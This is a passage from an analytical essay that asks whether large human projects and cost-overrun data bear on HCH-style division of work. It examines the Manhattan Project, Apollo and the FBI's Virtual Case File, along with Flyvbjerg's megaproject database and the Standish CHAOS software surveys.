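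The Virtual Case File was meant to replace the FBI's obsolete system for managing investigations. It was part of Trilogy, a programme that also renewed the bureau's computers and networks. Government Executive's *Review of FBI tech project finds millions in questionable expenses* (2006) gives Trilogy's original estimate as $380 million and its later cost as about $537 million. When the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported in 2005, the Virtual Case File had taken more than three years and $170 million and still did not work. An FBI official said the contractor had completed a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005).

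The audit blamed design changes during the work, poor early decisions and weak oversight. The Inspector General's office noted that even at that stage the FBI had no final requirements for the software. A congressional staff report found that by 2004 the bureau had identified 400 problems in early versions but never told the contractor, according to The New York Sun's *FBI Knew Flaws Of VCF Software But Pushed On*.

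### Which features separate the two groups

Cost growth does not distinguish the successes from the failures.

| Project | Early estimate | Later cost or estimate | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.5 billion (1942) | $2.2 billion | 4.4 times | Atomic bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo | $10 billion (1961) | $25.8 billion | 2.6 times | Six Moon landings |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion (1990) | $3.8 billion | 1.3 times | Sequence in 2003 |
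| Super Collider | $5.3 billion (1987) | Over $11 billion | Over 2.1 times | Cancelled after about $2 billion |
| Advanced Automation System | $2.5 billion (1983) | $5 billion (1992) | 2 times | Restructured, with parts kept |
| Trilogy | $0.38 billion (2001) | $0.54 billion | 1.4 times | New computers and networks, no case file |

These ratios are rough, because the estimates were made at different stages of planning and the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Still, the project with the largest growth is one of the most famous successes in history, and Trilogy grew about as little as the Human Genome Project.

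Secure funding probably matters more. Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him, and at Apollo's peak in 1966 NASA received about 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. The Super Collider depended on an annual vote and, as GAO pointed out, offered no direct benefit to national security. But the FBI and air traffic projects also received money for years, so funding can't explain those failures.

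Both the successes and the failures had talented people and a hierarchy. The Super Collider had leading physicists, large contractors worked on all three failures, and each of the six projects had somebody formally in charge. The failures also divided their labour. According to the Inspector General's office, the Justice Department required the FBI to use two contractors for Trilogy because it thought the programme was too large for one to manage.

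Trying rival approaches in parallel looks like a better candidate. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes the management scholars Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who attribute the project's success to parallel attempts combined with trial and error. They contrast this with the usual method of planning a project in fixed phases and controlling each one. But Apollo settled on one main design early, so success can't require parallel attempts.

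Parallel attempts also need a good test for choosing among them. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* simulates teams that face surprises they could not have listed in advance. When the teams could not try out the alternatives under realistic conditions, they did better by adjusting one approach as they learned than by running several and picking the best. An HCH tree could easily run parallel attempts, but for many of its questions it would have no test as clear as whether a reactor starts.

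How quickly bad news reached someone who could change the plan comes closest to separating the successes from the failures. Groves inspected the broken magnets himself and had them sent back to the manufacturer, and Low's board could order changes to the spacecraft. At the FBI, a list of 400 faults never reached the people writing the software. At the aviation agency, basic requirements stayed unsettled while the contractor worked. Shared context and testing both depend on this, because a team can't use a test result it never hears about.

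One problem with this comparison is that official historians wrote much of the record of the successes, while auditors, whose job was to find weak controls, wrote the record of the failures. The Manhattan Project had communication problems too. Groves, for example, did not know about the Navy's work.

Trilogy is a somewhat fairer comparison because the same agency ran both halves over the same years, with many of the same weaknesses in oversight. The bureau finished the new computers and networks, late and over budget, but never got a working case file system. One plausible reason is that each office can get new computers largely independently of the others, while the parts of a case file system all depend on an agreed account of how agents handle a case. The two halves also had different contractors, which may explain some of the difference.

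### What six chosen cases cannot show

Six cases are too few to identify the cause of success, even if every fact about them is right. If a coin toss decides whether each project has a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the feature perfectly separates the three successes from the three failures, in either direction. A writer who considers 20 such features has about a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that perfectly separates them.

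The outcomes were also less certain at the time than they now seem. In the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month. The electromagnetic plant was unreliable, the diffusion plant had no adequate barrier, and the plutonium gun had been abandoned. A public audit then might have read much like GAO's reports on the Super Collider. Groves avoided such an audit because the project was secret, and Gosling writes that secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. It's impossible to know whether the Super Collider would have recovered from its troubles with the same protection.

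Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had wartime atomic bomb programmes but, unlike the Manhattan Project, none of them produced a weapon before the war ended. They had fewer resources and faced other obstacles, so the comparison is weak evidence about division of labour itself. But any estimate of how often such efforts succeed should include all three.

### How much the workers knew

The Manhattan Project is a weaker model for HCH than its wartime secrecy might suggest. Most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, according to a historian quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* At the electromagnetic plant, many of the operators were young women from local high schools. Each watched two control panels, and managers told the men nearby not to talk to the women. The operators did useful work with almost no view of the whole, but other people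 had already decided what the panels should show. HCH would also have to divide the work of making such decisions.

The people who did that work shared much more. Oppenheimer proposed a laboratory closed to outsiders where scientists could exchange ideas freely, and Groves agreed. A committee of group leaders kept the divisions of Los Alamos in touch day to day. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, recalled that nobody else in the laboratory knew nearly as much as Oppenheimer. Groves relied on written reports for many decisions, rather like the person at the top of a question tree. But before one crucial report on the rival processes, a review committee spent two weeks travelling between the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley.

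Some people had the job of carrying context from place to place. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes how the project sent him to Chicago as a young physicist, before Los Alamos opened, to visit every group and learn its problems in enough detail to work on them. One group had spent three months on a problem that was solved in half an hour with an approach he suggested. This is somewhat encouraging for HCH, because Feynman was a newcomer with only a short briefing. But he got that briefing in conversation with people who worked hard to explain things to him, and he could ask about whatever he didn't follow.

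Feynman's later experience at Los Alamos comes closest to a direct test. He took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. They had finished three problems in nine months, and nobody had told them what the calculations were for. Feynman got permission to tell them, and by his account they then finished nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. He credited the explanation. But according to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, he also introduced coloured cards that let the group run calculations in parallel, which must account for some of the gain. HCH could easily do the same with explanations, since a question can include its purpose. Writing down everything a physicist picks up from months of conversation with colleagues would be harder.

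Of the three successes, the Human Genome Project is the most like HCH. Its centres could read their fragments separately, and they needed little more than the overlaps between fragments to fit them together. But the method left gaps, many in highly repetitive stretches of DNA, where fragments from different places look almost identical and an overlap can't show where each belongs. Researchers completed most of the missing stretches only in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

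## Cost and schedule records of megaprojects

Six chosen projects can't give a success rate. The largest attempt to estimate one is a database that Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of major programme management at Oxford, built with colleagues over more than two decades. In 2014 he summed up its results as the "iron law of megaprojects": "over budget, over time, over and over again". In *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (2017), he added "under benefits".

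If the iron law holds, the moon landing and the genome sequence are rare exceptions, and the argument from institutions to HCH loses much of its appeal. But the database records how results compared with forecasts. A project can miss its forecast because the people doing it couldn't solve the problem or because the forecast was bad, and only the first reason would count directly against HCH.

### What the database contains

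According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, strategy+business' review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, the database holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries. The projects date back to 1910 and include Olympic Games, nuclear power plants and NASA's James Webb Space Telescope. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner mentions 24 categories and more than 160 countries. The discrepancy is minor, but outsiders can't resolve it because the database is not public.

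Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, give the fullest account of how the data were collected, describing an earlier sample of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. No statistical agency collects such figures, so the researchers assembled them project by project from accounts, procurement records, auditors' data, questionnaires, interviews and other people's studies. They included every project of eight types, such as roads, dams and railways, for which they could find reliable documents. They set no minimum cost, so the sample isn't limited to billion-dollar megaprojects. They rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because they couldn't tell which year's prices a figure used.

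Flyvbjerg and Bester measure overrun from the estimate on which the owner decided to build, and they correct for inflation. Suppose a government approves a railway at $2 billion, signs contracts for $2.5 billion and ends up paying $3 billion in constant prices. The overrun is 50 percent by their measure, but it would be 20 percent if measured from the contracts. They use the earlier estimate because later ones come too late to influence the decision. For benefits, they compare first-year use, such as the number of passengers, with the forecast available when the owner decided to build.

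Costs in this sample averaged 39 percent above the estimate and benefits 6 percent below the forecast, with large differences between types of project. The cost overruns have a very fat tail. Their kurtosis, a measure of how heavily extreme values weigh in a distribution, is 724, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A few extreme overruns therefore pull the average well above the typical overrun.

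### One in a thousand or one in two hundred

Flyvbjerg estimated in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that about one megaproject in a thousand succeeds. He multiplied the chances of being on budget, being on schedule and delivering the promised benefits, each of which he put at roughly one in ten. He repeated the estimate in a 2017 article for the Cato Institute.

Multiplying is correct only if the three kinds of success are independent, so that a project that keeps to its budget is no more likely than any other to finish on time. That is unlikely, since delays cost money. Flyvbjerg reports that each extra year of construction goes with about 4.6 percentage points more overrun, which for London's $26 billion Crossrail would be $1.2 billion a year. The same inputs are compatible with any success rate from zero, if no project achieves all three, to one in ten, if the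 three always occur together. The upper figure is a hundred times his estimate.

Counting the projects that met all three targets avoids the problem. In Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*, Flyvbjerg reports that 8.5 percent of projects met their budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered their benefits. That 0.5 percent, or five in a thousand, is five times the earlier figure but within the margin he allowed in 2014, when he noted that a two-in-ten chance of meeting each target would give eight successes in a thousand.

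If one project in ten keeps to its budget and one in ten to its schedule, and the two are independent, only 1 percent will do both. A joint rate of 8.5 percent would then mean that nearly every project on budget was also on time. But Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives newer figures from Alexander Budzier, an Oxford researcher who has written with Flyvbjerg, for a set that has grown to more than 22,000 projects. Half came in on budget or better, 8 percent met both budget and schedule, and again about 0.5 percent achieved all three.

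With half the projects on budget, the 8 percent alone no longer shows that projects on budget were more likely than others to finish on time. That depends on the share of all projects that finished on time, which these figures don't include. The table gives the results for three possible values of that share.

| Share of all projects on time | Share that would meet both targets if unrelated | Share that met both | On time among projects within budget | On time among projects over budget |
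|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| 16% | 8% | 8% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 16% | 24% |

If Flyvbjerg's old estimate that one in ten projects finish on schedule still holds, projects within budget were four times as likely to be on time as the others. This seems the most plausible case, because delays add to costs. If 16 percent of all projects were on time, budget and schedule would be unrelated. If more than 16 percent were, projects within budget would be less likely to be on time than the others, which might happen if managers often paid extra to finish sooner.

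The 0.5 percent figure is harder to trust than the 8 percent figure. It implies that only one in sixteen of the projects that met budget and schedule also delivered the promised benefits, which is surprising when benefits in the 2,062-project sample averaged only 6 percent below forecast. Missing data might explain this, since only 327 of those 2,062 projects had figures for both costs and benefits. If the larger database has similar gaps, either the 0.5 percent comes from a small part of it, or the count treats unknown benefits as undelivered, which would make success look rarer than it is.

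The claim that nine in ten projects exceed their budgets also has a narrower basis than the iron law suggests. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports it for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. In the set of 22,000, about half went over budget. Average overruns can still be large, because overruns tend to be larger than underruns. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the two were about equally common in the Netherlands, but overruns averaged 41.3 percent and underruns 13.9 percent. With equal numbers of each, the average project would cost about 14 percent more than its estimate.

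### Why estimates come out too low

In Flyvbjerg and Bester's sample, none of the eight project types cost less, or delivered more benefits, than forecast on average. If forecasters made only random errors, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and some types would cost less than forecast on average.

Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute much of this to optimism. In a conversation they describe, the chief executive of an infrastructure company blamed delays, unexpected geology and rising prices for his high-speed railway going far over budget. They replied that these are normal on such projects, and that his planners had assumed without good reason that this railway would have less trouble than others. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, in which people estimate from their plan for the current job and neglect how similar jobs went.

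The main statistical evidence that optimism causes the bias is that the bias has lasted. Flyvbjerg and Bester found no reduction in 86 years of data, whereas forecasts should have improved along with forecasting techniques if poor techniques were the cause. But we would also expect the bias to last if planners lie because lying gets projects approved. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledged this possibility when they told the chief executive that the cause was optimism unless his company had deliberately misrepresented the figures.

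The best evidence of deliberate underestimation comes from people who admitted it or got caught. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a 2013 newspaper column that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Flyvbjerg says that the premier of New South Wales deceived his parliament about the cost of the Sydney Opera House to get it approved. Executives on a nuclear project in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about its cost and completion date. These cases prove that the practice exists but can't establish how common it is, because most planners who deliberately underestimate will neither confess nor be prosecuted.

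An honest estimate can also turn out too low because contractors rigged the bidding. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* considers a large fraud in Dutch construction tenders as a possible explanation for high costs. Projects that the government decided on before 2000 ran 18.8 percent over on average, while later ones came in 18 percent under. The difference is barely statistically significant, and other things may have changed around 2000.

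Selection can produce overruns even when cost estimates are honest and unbiased. Suppose a government receives ten proposals for equally useful railways, each of which would really cost $1 billion. The estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of $200 million. The government builds the railway with the lowest estimate, which on average will be about $690 million. That railway then runs about 45 percent over budget. With only three proposals, the overrun would be about 20 percent.

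Flyvbjerg calls a harsher version of this "survival of the unfittest". When promoters compete for funds by shading their figures, the projects that look best on paper have the most distorted forecasts, so they will disappoint the most. It is very difficult to measure how much of the recorded overrun comes from selection. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this, noting that an unbuilt project has no final cost to compare with its estimate.

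HCH would avoid some of these causes, because Ought's idealized workers all want to help and so would not understate a question's difficulty to get a bigger budget. Honest optimism would remain, and copies of one person would probably all be optimistic about the same things. Selection would remain too, because if Ruth, the network engineer at the top of the tree, asks for ten plans and takes the one that has the lowest estimate, she will tend to get the plan whose author overlooked the most. She could use Flyvbjerg's remedy, which is to find out how far similar plans exceeded their estimates in the past and add that much to the new estimate.

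### The dispute over baselines, scope and sampling

Walsh and Walker (2021), in *Re-Evaluating Megaproject Cost Overruns*, cite an earlier paper by Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui for the claim that the focus on overruns rests on highly misleading data. Their own objection is that clients often change what they want over the many years of a megaproject, so the first and last prices are for different products. They looked at three megaprojects in the Gulf whose costs had risen by 17 to 113 percent, and concluded that even a doubled price does not necessarily mean a project is over budget.

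These cases are weak evidence. Walsh and Walker approached the six consultancies working on eight megaprojects in Qatar, and three agreed to take part. The consultants supplied the figures, disguised them for confidentiality and explained the increases on jobs they were monitoring. Walsh and Walker acknowledge that the consultants' involvement may make their explanations less valid. They also measure cost growth from the contract sum and treat this as equivalent to Flyvbjerg's method, though his baseline is the decision to build, which may come much earlier.

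Flyvbjerg and Bester answer the general objection by arguing that changes of scope are a symptom. Planners know that scope tends to grow, just as they know that tunnels run into bad rock, and they keep making too little allowance for it. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the forecast was good, but it is less convincing as evidence that the people on the project failed at anything. An airport may cost more because its owner added a second terminal when traffic boomed, or because the designers forgot the drains. Both are changes of scope, and total costs record both simply as overruns, but only the forgotten drains show that somebody failed to work out what the job required.

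Measured overruns also depend on the choice of baseline. Flyvbjerg and Bester dismiss some rival studies as "junk science" because, they say, the studies pool figures with incompatible baselines and leave out extreme cases for no good reason. A late baseline hides earlier cost growth. But an owner who commits on the basis of a sketch knows much less than one who waits for a detailed design, and will usually have a larger overrun on an identical building. The database therefore partly measures how early organizations commit.

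Sampling matters most when estimating a base rate. Flyvbjerg and Bester included projects for which data were available, and they argue that this makes projects look better than they are, since well-run projects keep better records and owners of bad ones often withhold theirs. The bias could also run the other way, because some of the data came from auditors, who have good reason to look at projects in trouble.

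Chapman (2024) avoids this problem in *Project delivery performance* by covering all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. He names the schemes and uses public data that others can check, which he contrasts with the unpublished data behind the usual claims. Among the 134 schemes with cost figures, the median went 2.4 percent over budget and the mean overrun was 10.4 percent. About 42 percent came in on or under budget, and their total savings slightly exceeded the total extra cost of the rest.

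Roads in Flyvbjerg and Bester's sample ran over budget by 24 percent on average, more than twice Chapman's mean. Chapman also cites a study of 620 Norwegian road projects with a mean overrun of 7.9 percent. The samples cover different countries and periods, so the lower figures don't prove that the database overstates overruns, but they are hard to reconcile with the belief that the true figures must be worse than the recorded ones.

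Most of the English schemes were small by Flyvbjerg's standards. Half cost about £21 million or less and the most expensive cost £489 million, so they provide little evidence about projects with budgets in the billions. Within that range, larger schemes did not obviously do worse. Ten of the eleven schemes with forecasts of £150 million or more came in below forecast.

The English record also improved, from a median overrun of 11 percent for schemes finished by 2008 to a median underrun of 6 percent for those finished later. Chapman credits better estimating, procurement and management, but he doesn't separate their effect from that of the recession after 2007, which may have helped by lowering contractors' prices. Either way, the improvement is a counterexample to the idea that large organizations never learn to forecast their costs.

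Benefits are a weaker part of Chapman's case. Evaluators compared each scheme's expected lifetime benefits with its costs at approval and again one or five years after opening. The median ratio of benefits to costs fell from 4.3 to 2.9, and two-thirds of the schemes did worse than forecast. This suggests systematic bias in planning, contrary to Chapman's conclusion. Optimism could explain it, and so could selection, if the government favoured schemes with high forecast ratios. According to the later evaluations, 93 percent of the schemes were still worth at least what they cost, but the agency itself carried out those evaluations and relied on forecasts for most of each road's life.

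### Projects that never reach the record

Cost overruns and first-year benefits can be calculated only for projects that have a final cost and a year of operation. Flyvbjerg and Bester collected data on completed projects, so abandoned ones are largely absent. Abandoned projects are awkward to add because their unspent budgets can look like savings. Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider after about $2 billion of its original $5.3 billion budget had been spent, which could be wrongly recorded as a 62 percent saving.

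Leaving out abandoned projects makes the success rate look too high. If 85 of 1,000 finished projects met their budget and schedule, and owners gave up on another 200, the true rate is 85 in 1,200, or 7.1 percent instead of 8.5 percent. The average overrun among finished projects probably also understates the average for all projects, because owners are more likely to give up when costs are rising fast. The correction may be small for construction. Flyvbjerg observes that once work has begun, money already spent and political commitments typically make a megaproject impossible to drop.

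Leaving out proposals rejected before construction has the opposite effect on recorded overruns. In the ten-railway example, the database omits nine honest estimates and includes only the most mistaken one, which makes planners look worse at forecasting than they are. So the record may overstate both how biased a typical estimate is and how often a typical attempt succeeds.

### Whether an overrun is a failure

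A cost overrun compares the final cost with the estimate, so a large overrun can come from a high cost or a low estimate. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400 percent over budget, although its engineers and builders were clearly able to solve the problem of building it. If its promoters had announced the final cost at the start, the same construction history would have involved no overrun.

The Channel Tunnel better illustrates how a project can work and still disappoint. Trains run through it every day, but it cost 80 percent more to build than forecast, its revenues were half the forecast, and its investors lost heavily. An economic evaluation concluded that Britain would have been better off without it. The tunnel is evidence that organizations can divide a difficult engineering problem, but not that they can judge which problems are worth solving. HCH is meant to help with both kinds of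 question.

Flyvbjerg and Bester's remedy for overruns, reference class forecasting, also implies that many overruns are forecasting errors. A planner sets aside the details of the project, finds the distribution of overruns among similar past projects and raises the estimate accordingly. If 80 percent of comparable railways ran over by no more than 60 percent, adding 60 percent to the estimate should give about an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory for some public projects, and Flyvbjerg and Bester cite several independent evaluations that found it accurate. Because the method changes only the estimate and not how the project is built, an overrun that it removes is not evidence that the work was too hard.

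The economist Albert Hirschman went further in 1967 and argued that low estimates can be useful. In his view, planners underestimate both how hard a project will be and their own ability to solve problems, and they would never start if they saw the difficulties in advance. Because a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, they commit themselves, run into trouble and then find solutions they could not have planned. Hirschman based this on 11 development projects, including a paper mill in Pakistan that was the largest in Asia when it opened.

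If Hirschman is right, people often solve problems for which no adequate decomposition existed at the outset, and overruns come from finding a better one along the way. That would be encouraging for HCH. But his evidence, like famous successes in general, is unreliable because it was selected in favor of success. According to Flyvbjerg's 2014 paper, Hirschman told a colleague that he had deliberately slanted the analysis "to emphasize unexpected successes". John Sawyer, whose earlier study of canals and railways inspired Hirschman, admitted to leaving out the failures.

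Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on the 327 projects that had figures for both costs and benefits. They took Hirschman to predict that when costs exceed the forecast, benefits will typically exceed it by even more. One German light railway fits this prediction, having cost 78 percent more than planned and delivered 158 percent more benefits. On average, though, costs were 53 percent above forecast and benefits were 11 percent below. The hiding hand was malevolent in 78 percent of the projects, meaning that the benefits didn't make up for the costs, and benevolent in the other 22 percent.

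Cost overruns and traffic shortfalls can compound. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that twelve urban railways cost an average of 40.3 percent more than forecast and carried an average of 47.8 percent less traffic. Based on those averages, the construction cost per passenger was about 2.7 times the forecast.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also checked whether planners who had been through one hard project judged the next more soberly, as Hirschman expected. They found that cost overruns neither rose nor fell over the decades, and benefit shortfalls grew by about 0.5 percent a year.

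The test is good evidence against Hirschman's claim that pleasant surprises are typical. It is weaker evidence that the projects were mistakes, because percentage errors don't measure how valuable a project was to begin with. If a road is forecast to cost $1 billion and bring $3 billion in benefits, the average errors in the sample would make it cost $1.53 billion and bring $2.67 billion. This is a malevolent hiding hand by Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's definition, but the road is still well worth building. If the forecast benefits had been $1.5 billion, the same errors would have made it a loss. With these errors, a project breaks even when its forecast benefits are about 1.7 times its forecast cost. The typical English road in Chapman's study started far above that ratio.

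First-year use is also a crude proxy for benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reply that projects with a poor first year tend to have poor later years, as with the Channel Tunnel, where traffic had not caught up with the forecasts after 20 years. But even long-run use would not show whether people overcame unexpected difficulties, which is what interested Hirschman. Suppose engineers discover that a dam's foundations are unsound and invent a way to stabilize them at great expense, and the dam then generates exactly the forecast amount of power. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's method would count the project as evidence against Hirschman, although the engineers showed the kind of creativity he described.

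Walsh and Walker mention two defences of Hirschman along these lines. Lepenies holds that Hirschman's observations remain sound in principle, and Ika reviewed 161 World Bank-funded projects and found evidence that both problem-solving and luck played a part. Neither claim re-establishes the general law, since problem-solving can be common without making up for the costs of most projects. Ika's kind of evidence is more relevant to HCH than a ratio of costs to passengers, because a defender of HCH needs to know whether the engineers solved the problem, and can accept that the solution was expensive.

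Forecast errors would still cause problems inside a question tree. In Ought's design, whoever asks a subquestion also sets its budget, and so has to guess how hard it is before anyone has worked on it. If those guesses resemble the estimates for dams and railways, most will be somewhat low and a few will be far too low. If one subquestion in ten needs far more than its budget and comes back unanswered, a person who depends on ten of them will usually be missing at least one answer. She can ask again with a larger budget, as owners of megaprojects do when they add funds, provided she can tell an unfinished answer from a finished one.

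## Software projects: surveys, databases and extreme overruns

Software development resembles HCH more closely than railway building does. Its product is text, which people write in parts, often knowing little beyond their own, and the parts have to fit together exactly. Steel prices and bad rock play no role, so when a software project goes wrong, the most likely reasons are that somebody's thinking failed or that the customer wanted something different by the end. A trustworthy failure rate for software would therefore be more informative about HCH than one for dams. The most famous rate isn't trustworthy, but in better data the typical finished project costs about what its owner expected, while a few cost many times more.

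### The CHAOS report

In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, surveyed IT executives about their software projects. *CHAOS* (Standish Group, 1995) reports responses from 365 executives, whose organizations had 8,380 applications in total. The firm counted a project as successful only if it finished on time, on budget and with every feature originally specified. It called a project "challenged" if it finished but missed these targets, and "impaired" if the owner cancelled it.

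By these definitions, 16.2 percent of projects succeeded, 52.7 percent were challenged and 31.1 percent were cancelled. The success rate was 9 percent at companies with annual revenue above $500 million and 28 percent at companies with revenue of $100–200 million. Challenged projects had on average 61 percent of the features their owners had specified. The most quoted figure was an average cost overrun of 189 percent.

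When the firm asked why owners cancel projects, executives most often named incomplete requirements and lack of user involvement. These were only opinions, and no reason drew more than about 13 percent of the responses. Both reasons involve failing to pass on what the customer needs, which is also a danger for HCH. A project manager at an insurance company recalled that thirty people had delivered an application two years late, more than a year after the company stopped selling the product it was for. A copy of Ruth deep in a question tree could likewise spend her whole budget on work that nobody above her still needs.

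The Standish Group has claimed that its surveys are the most widely quoted statistics in the IT industry. In their 2006 critique, *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken thought this might well be true. The figures suited people who wanted to argue for more research or better management methods, and Jørgensen and Moløkken admit that they had repeated them uncritically. Managers could also take comfort from them. One review of a project that had run 146 percent over budget concluded that this wasn't so bad, because the industry average was 189 percent. *The Impact of IT Projects Complexity on Cost Overruns and Schedule Delays* (2022) still includes percentages from a 2004 Standish study in its background section.

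### What the 189 percent meant

Jørgensen and Moløkken could not find a definition of the 189 percent figure. Standish described it in one place as the average overrun of challenged projects and in another as the average for challenged and cancelled projects together. A third description was that challenged projects cost 189 percent *of* their estimates, which would be an overrun of only 89 percent. In a sample of 50 web documents that quoted the figure, half the writers took it as a 189 percent overrun and half used wording that implied 89 percent.

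The original report gives enough detail to check the 189 percent average. It sorts the overruns into six bands, from under 20 percent to over 400 percent, with 4.4 percent of responses in the top band. If the projects in the other bands were at the midpoints of their bands, those in the top band would need to average about 2,500 percent to bring the overall average to 189 percent. If the top band averaged a more ordinary 500 percent, the overall average would be about 99 percent, which is close to 89 percent.

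The wording also suggests that the writers confused "percent of the estimate" with "percent over the estimate". According to the text, almost a third of the projects had overruns of 150 to 200 percent, but only 10.2 percent are in the table's band for overruns of 101 to 200 percent. The band for 51 to 100 percent holds 29.6 percent of the projects, and those cost 151 to 200 percent of their estimates. The text on delays has the same discrepancy, so the confusion is almost certain. Standish Group's *Extreme Chaos* (2001) repeated the mistake when it compared a new overrun of 45 percent with "189% over the original cost estimates" in 1994. Much of that apparent improvement comes from the error.

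Even 89 percent is high, because it leaves out the successful projects. Counting those as having no overrun lowers the average to roughly 70 percent. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found overruns of 33 or 34 percent. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen concluded that 60–80 percent of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule and that average overruns are 30–40 percent.

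The sampling may explain part of the gap. According to a later Standish publication that Jørgensen and Moløkken quote, the firm contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If the executives answered with the failures they remembered best, the survey overrepresents failures, which is the reverse of survivorship bias. The bias would be smaller if each executive reported on every project in the company, which is possible given the average of 23 applications per respondent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how the firm had chosen its projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free.

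The results of later Standish surveys also changed in ways that are hard to believe. InfoQ reports that between 1994 and 1996 the share of failed projects rose from 31 to 40 percent while the average overrun fell from 189 to 142 percent. The shift worried Standish's founder and his colleagues enough that they held back the 1996 survey while they investigated.

### Success as a test of the estimate

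The computer scientists Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef criticized the definitions themselves in 2010. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg 2012) summarizes their work as showing that an organization harms itself by using Standish's categories. One way this can happen is that managers pad their estimates. Suppose two managers each run ten projects, and each project costs $1 million. One manager makes honest estimates that are too low half the time, and so has at most five successes. The other asks for $2 million every time and has ten. A company that rewards success by this definition will get larger estimates, and perhaps shorter lists of promised features, without getting better at writing software.

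Company records show that the definition can hide the size of overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Double Whammy*, review data that Eveleens and Verhoef collected in an earlier study. In one large organization with 867 projects, the median project cost 38 percent less than its budget, but on average projects ran 286 percent over. Most of these projects would pass Standish's cost test, but the ones that failed must have included some enormous overruns. A simple count of successes and failures treats those the same as an overrun of 5 percent.

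### How often owners cancel

Cancellation rates depend less on the estimate, since a project either delivers something or it doesn't, but they still vary a great deal. In Standish's surveys, the rate fell from 31 percent in 1994 to 18 percent in 2004, then stood at 24 percent in 2008 and 21 percent in 2010. The software measurement specialist Capers Jones reported a rise from 13 percent in 2000 to 29 percent in 2008. In a British survey of 421 projects, the rate was 9 percent. The 1994 rate comes from the CHAOS report, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg collected the other figures in *Double Whammy*.

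*A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008), by Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru, describes two global web surveys of IT departments, conducted in 2005 and 2007. El Emam and Koru concluded that most software projects deliver and that people have perhaps exaggerated the software crisis. They still thought the failure rate was arguably high for an applied discipline when they counted both cancelled projects and finished projects that performed badly.

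A cancellation rate of between a tenth and a third therefore seems plausible, but not every cancellation counts against divided labour. In Standish's survey, 7.5 percent of the reasons for cancelling were that the company no longer needed the software, and another 10.6 percent were lack of resources. ESJ's *Study finds quality improvement projects have lower failure rate* (2005) opens with the observation that cancelling a project is sometimes the smartest thing an organization can do. None of these rates isolates the cases that matter most for HCH, in which people gave up because they could not get the parts to work together.

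### Records of 5,392 projects

Project records avoid some of the weaknesses of executives' memories. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) analyses 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. This data set is separate from the broader one on megaprojects. About half of the projects came from companies. The researchers asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, but some of those were consultancies with records on many clients, so this half covers 872 firms. Data on the other half came from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests.

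For each project, the researchers divided the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case. They call this ratio the cost overrun, so a value of 1 means that the project was on budget. The median was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The highest value was 280, for a small software customization job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Of the IT projects that went over budget, 26.5 percent more than doubled in cost. The paper gives this figure as the share of "the observations" with a ratio above 2, which could be misread as a share of all projects. *Author's clarification* (2023) gives the counts. Of the 4,677 projects with a known ratio, 1,870 (40 percent) had a ratio above 1, meaning they went over budget, and 495 (10.6 percent) had a ratio above 2.

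Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which large IT projects ran 45 percent over budget on average. In a press release about the paper for the IT University of Copenhagen, Jensen (2022), in *Flyvbjerg*, instead claimed that 45 percent of large IT projects go over budget.

An overrun rate of 40 percent is well below the 60–80 percent in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, though their range also covers effort and schedule. As with the megaproject records, selection may have made the new figure too favourable, because the companies in the sample volunteered their data and the researchers left out terminated projects. If owners cancel one project in five, a 60 percent chance of staying within budget among finished projects becomes 48 percent among all projects started.

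### An average that may not exist

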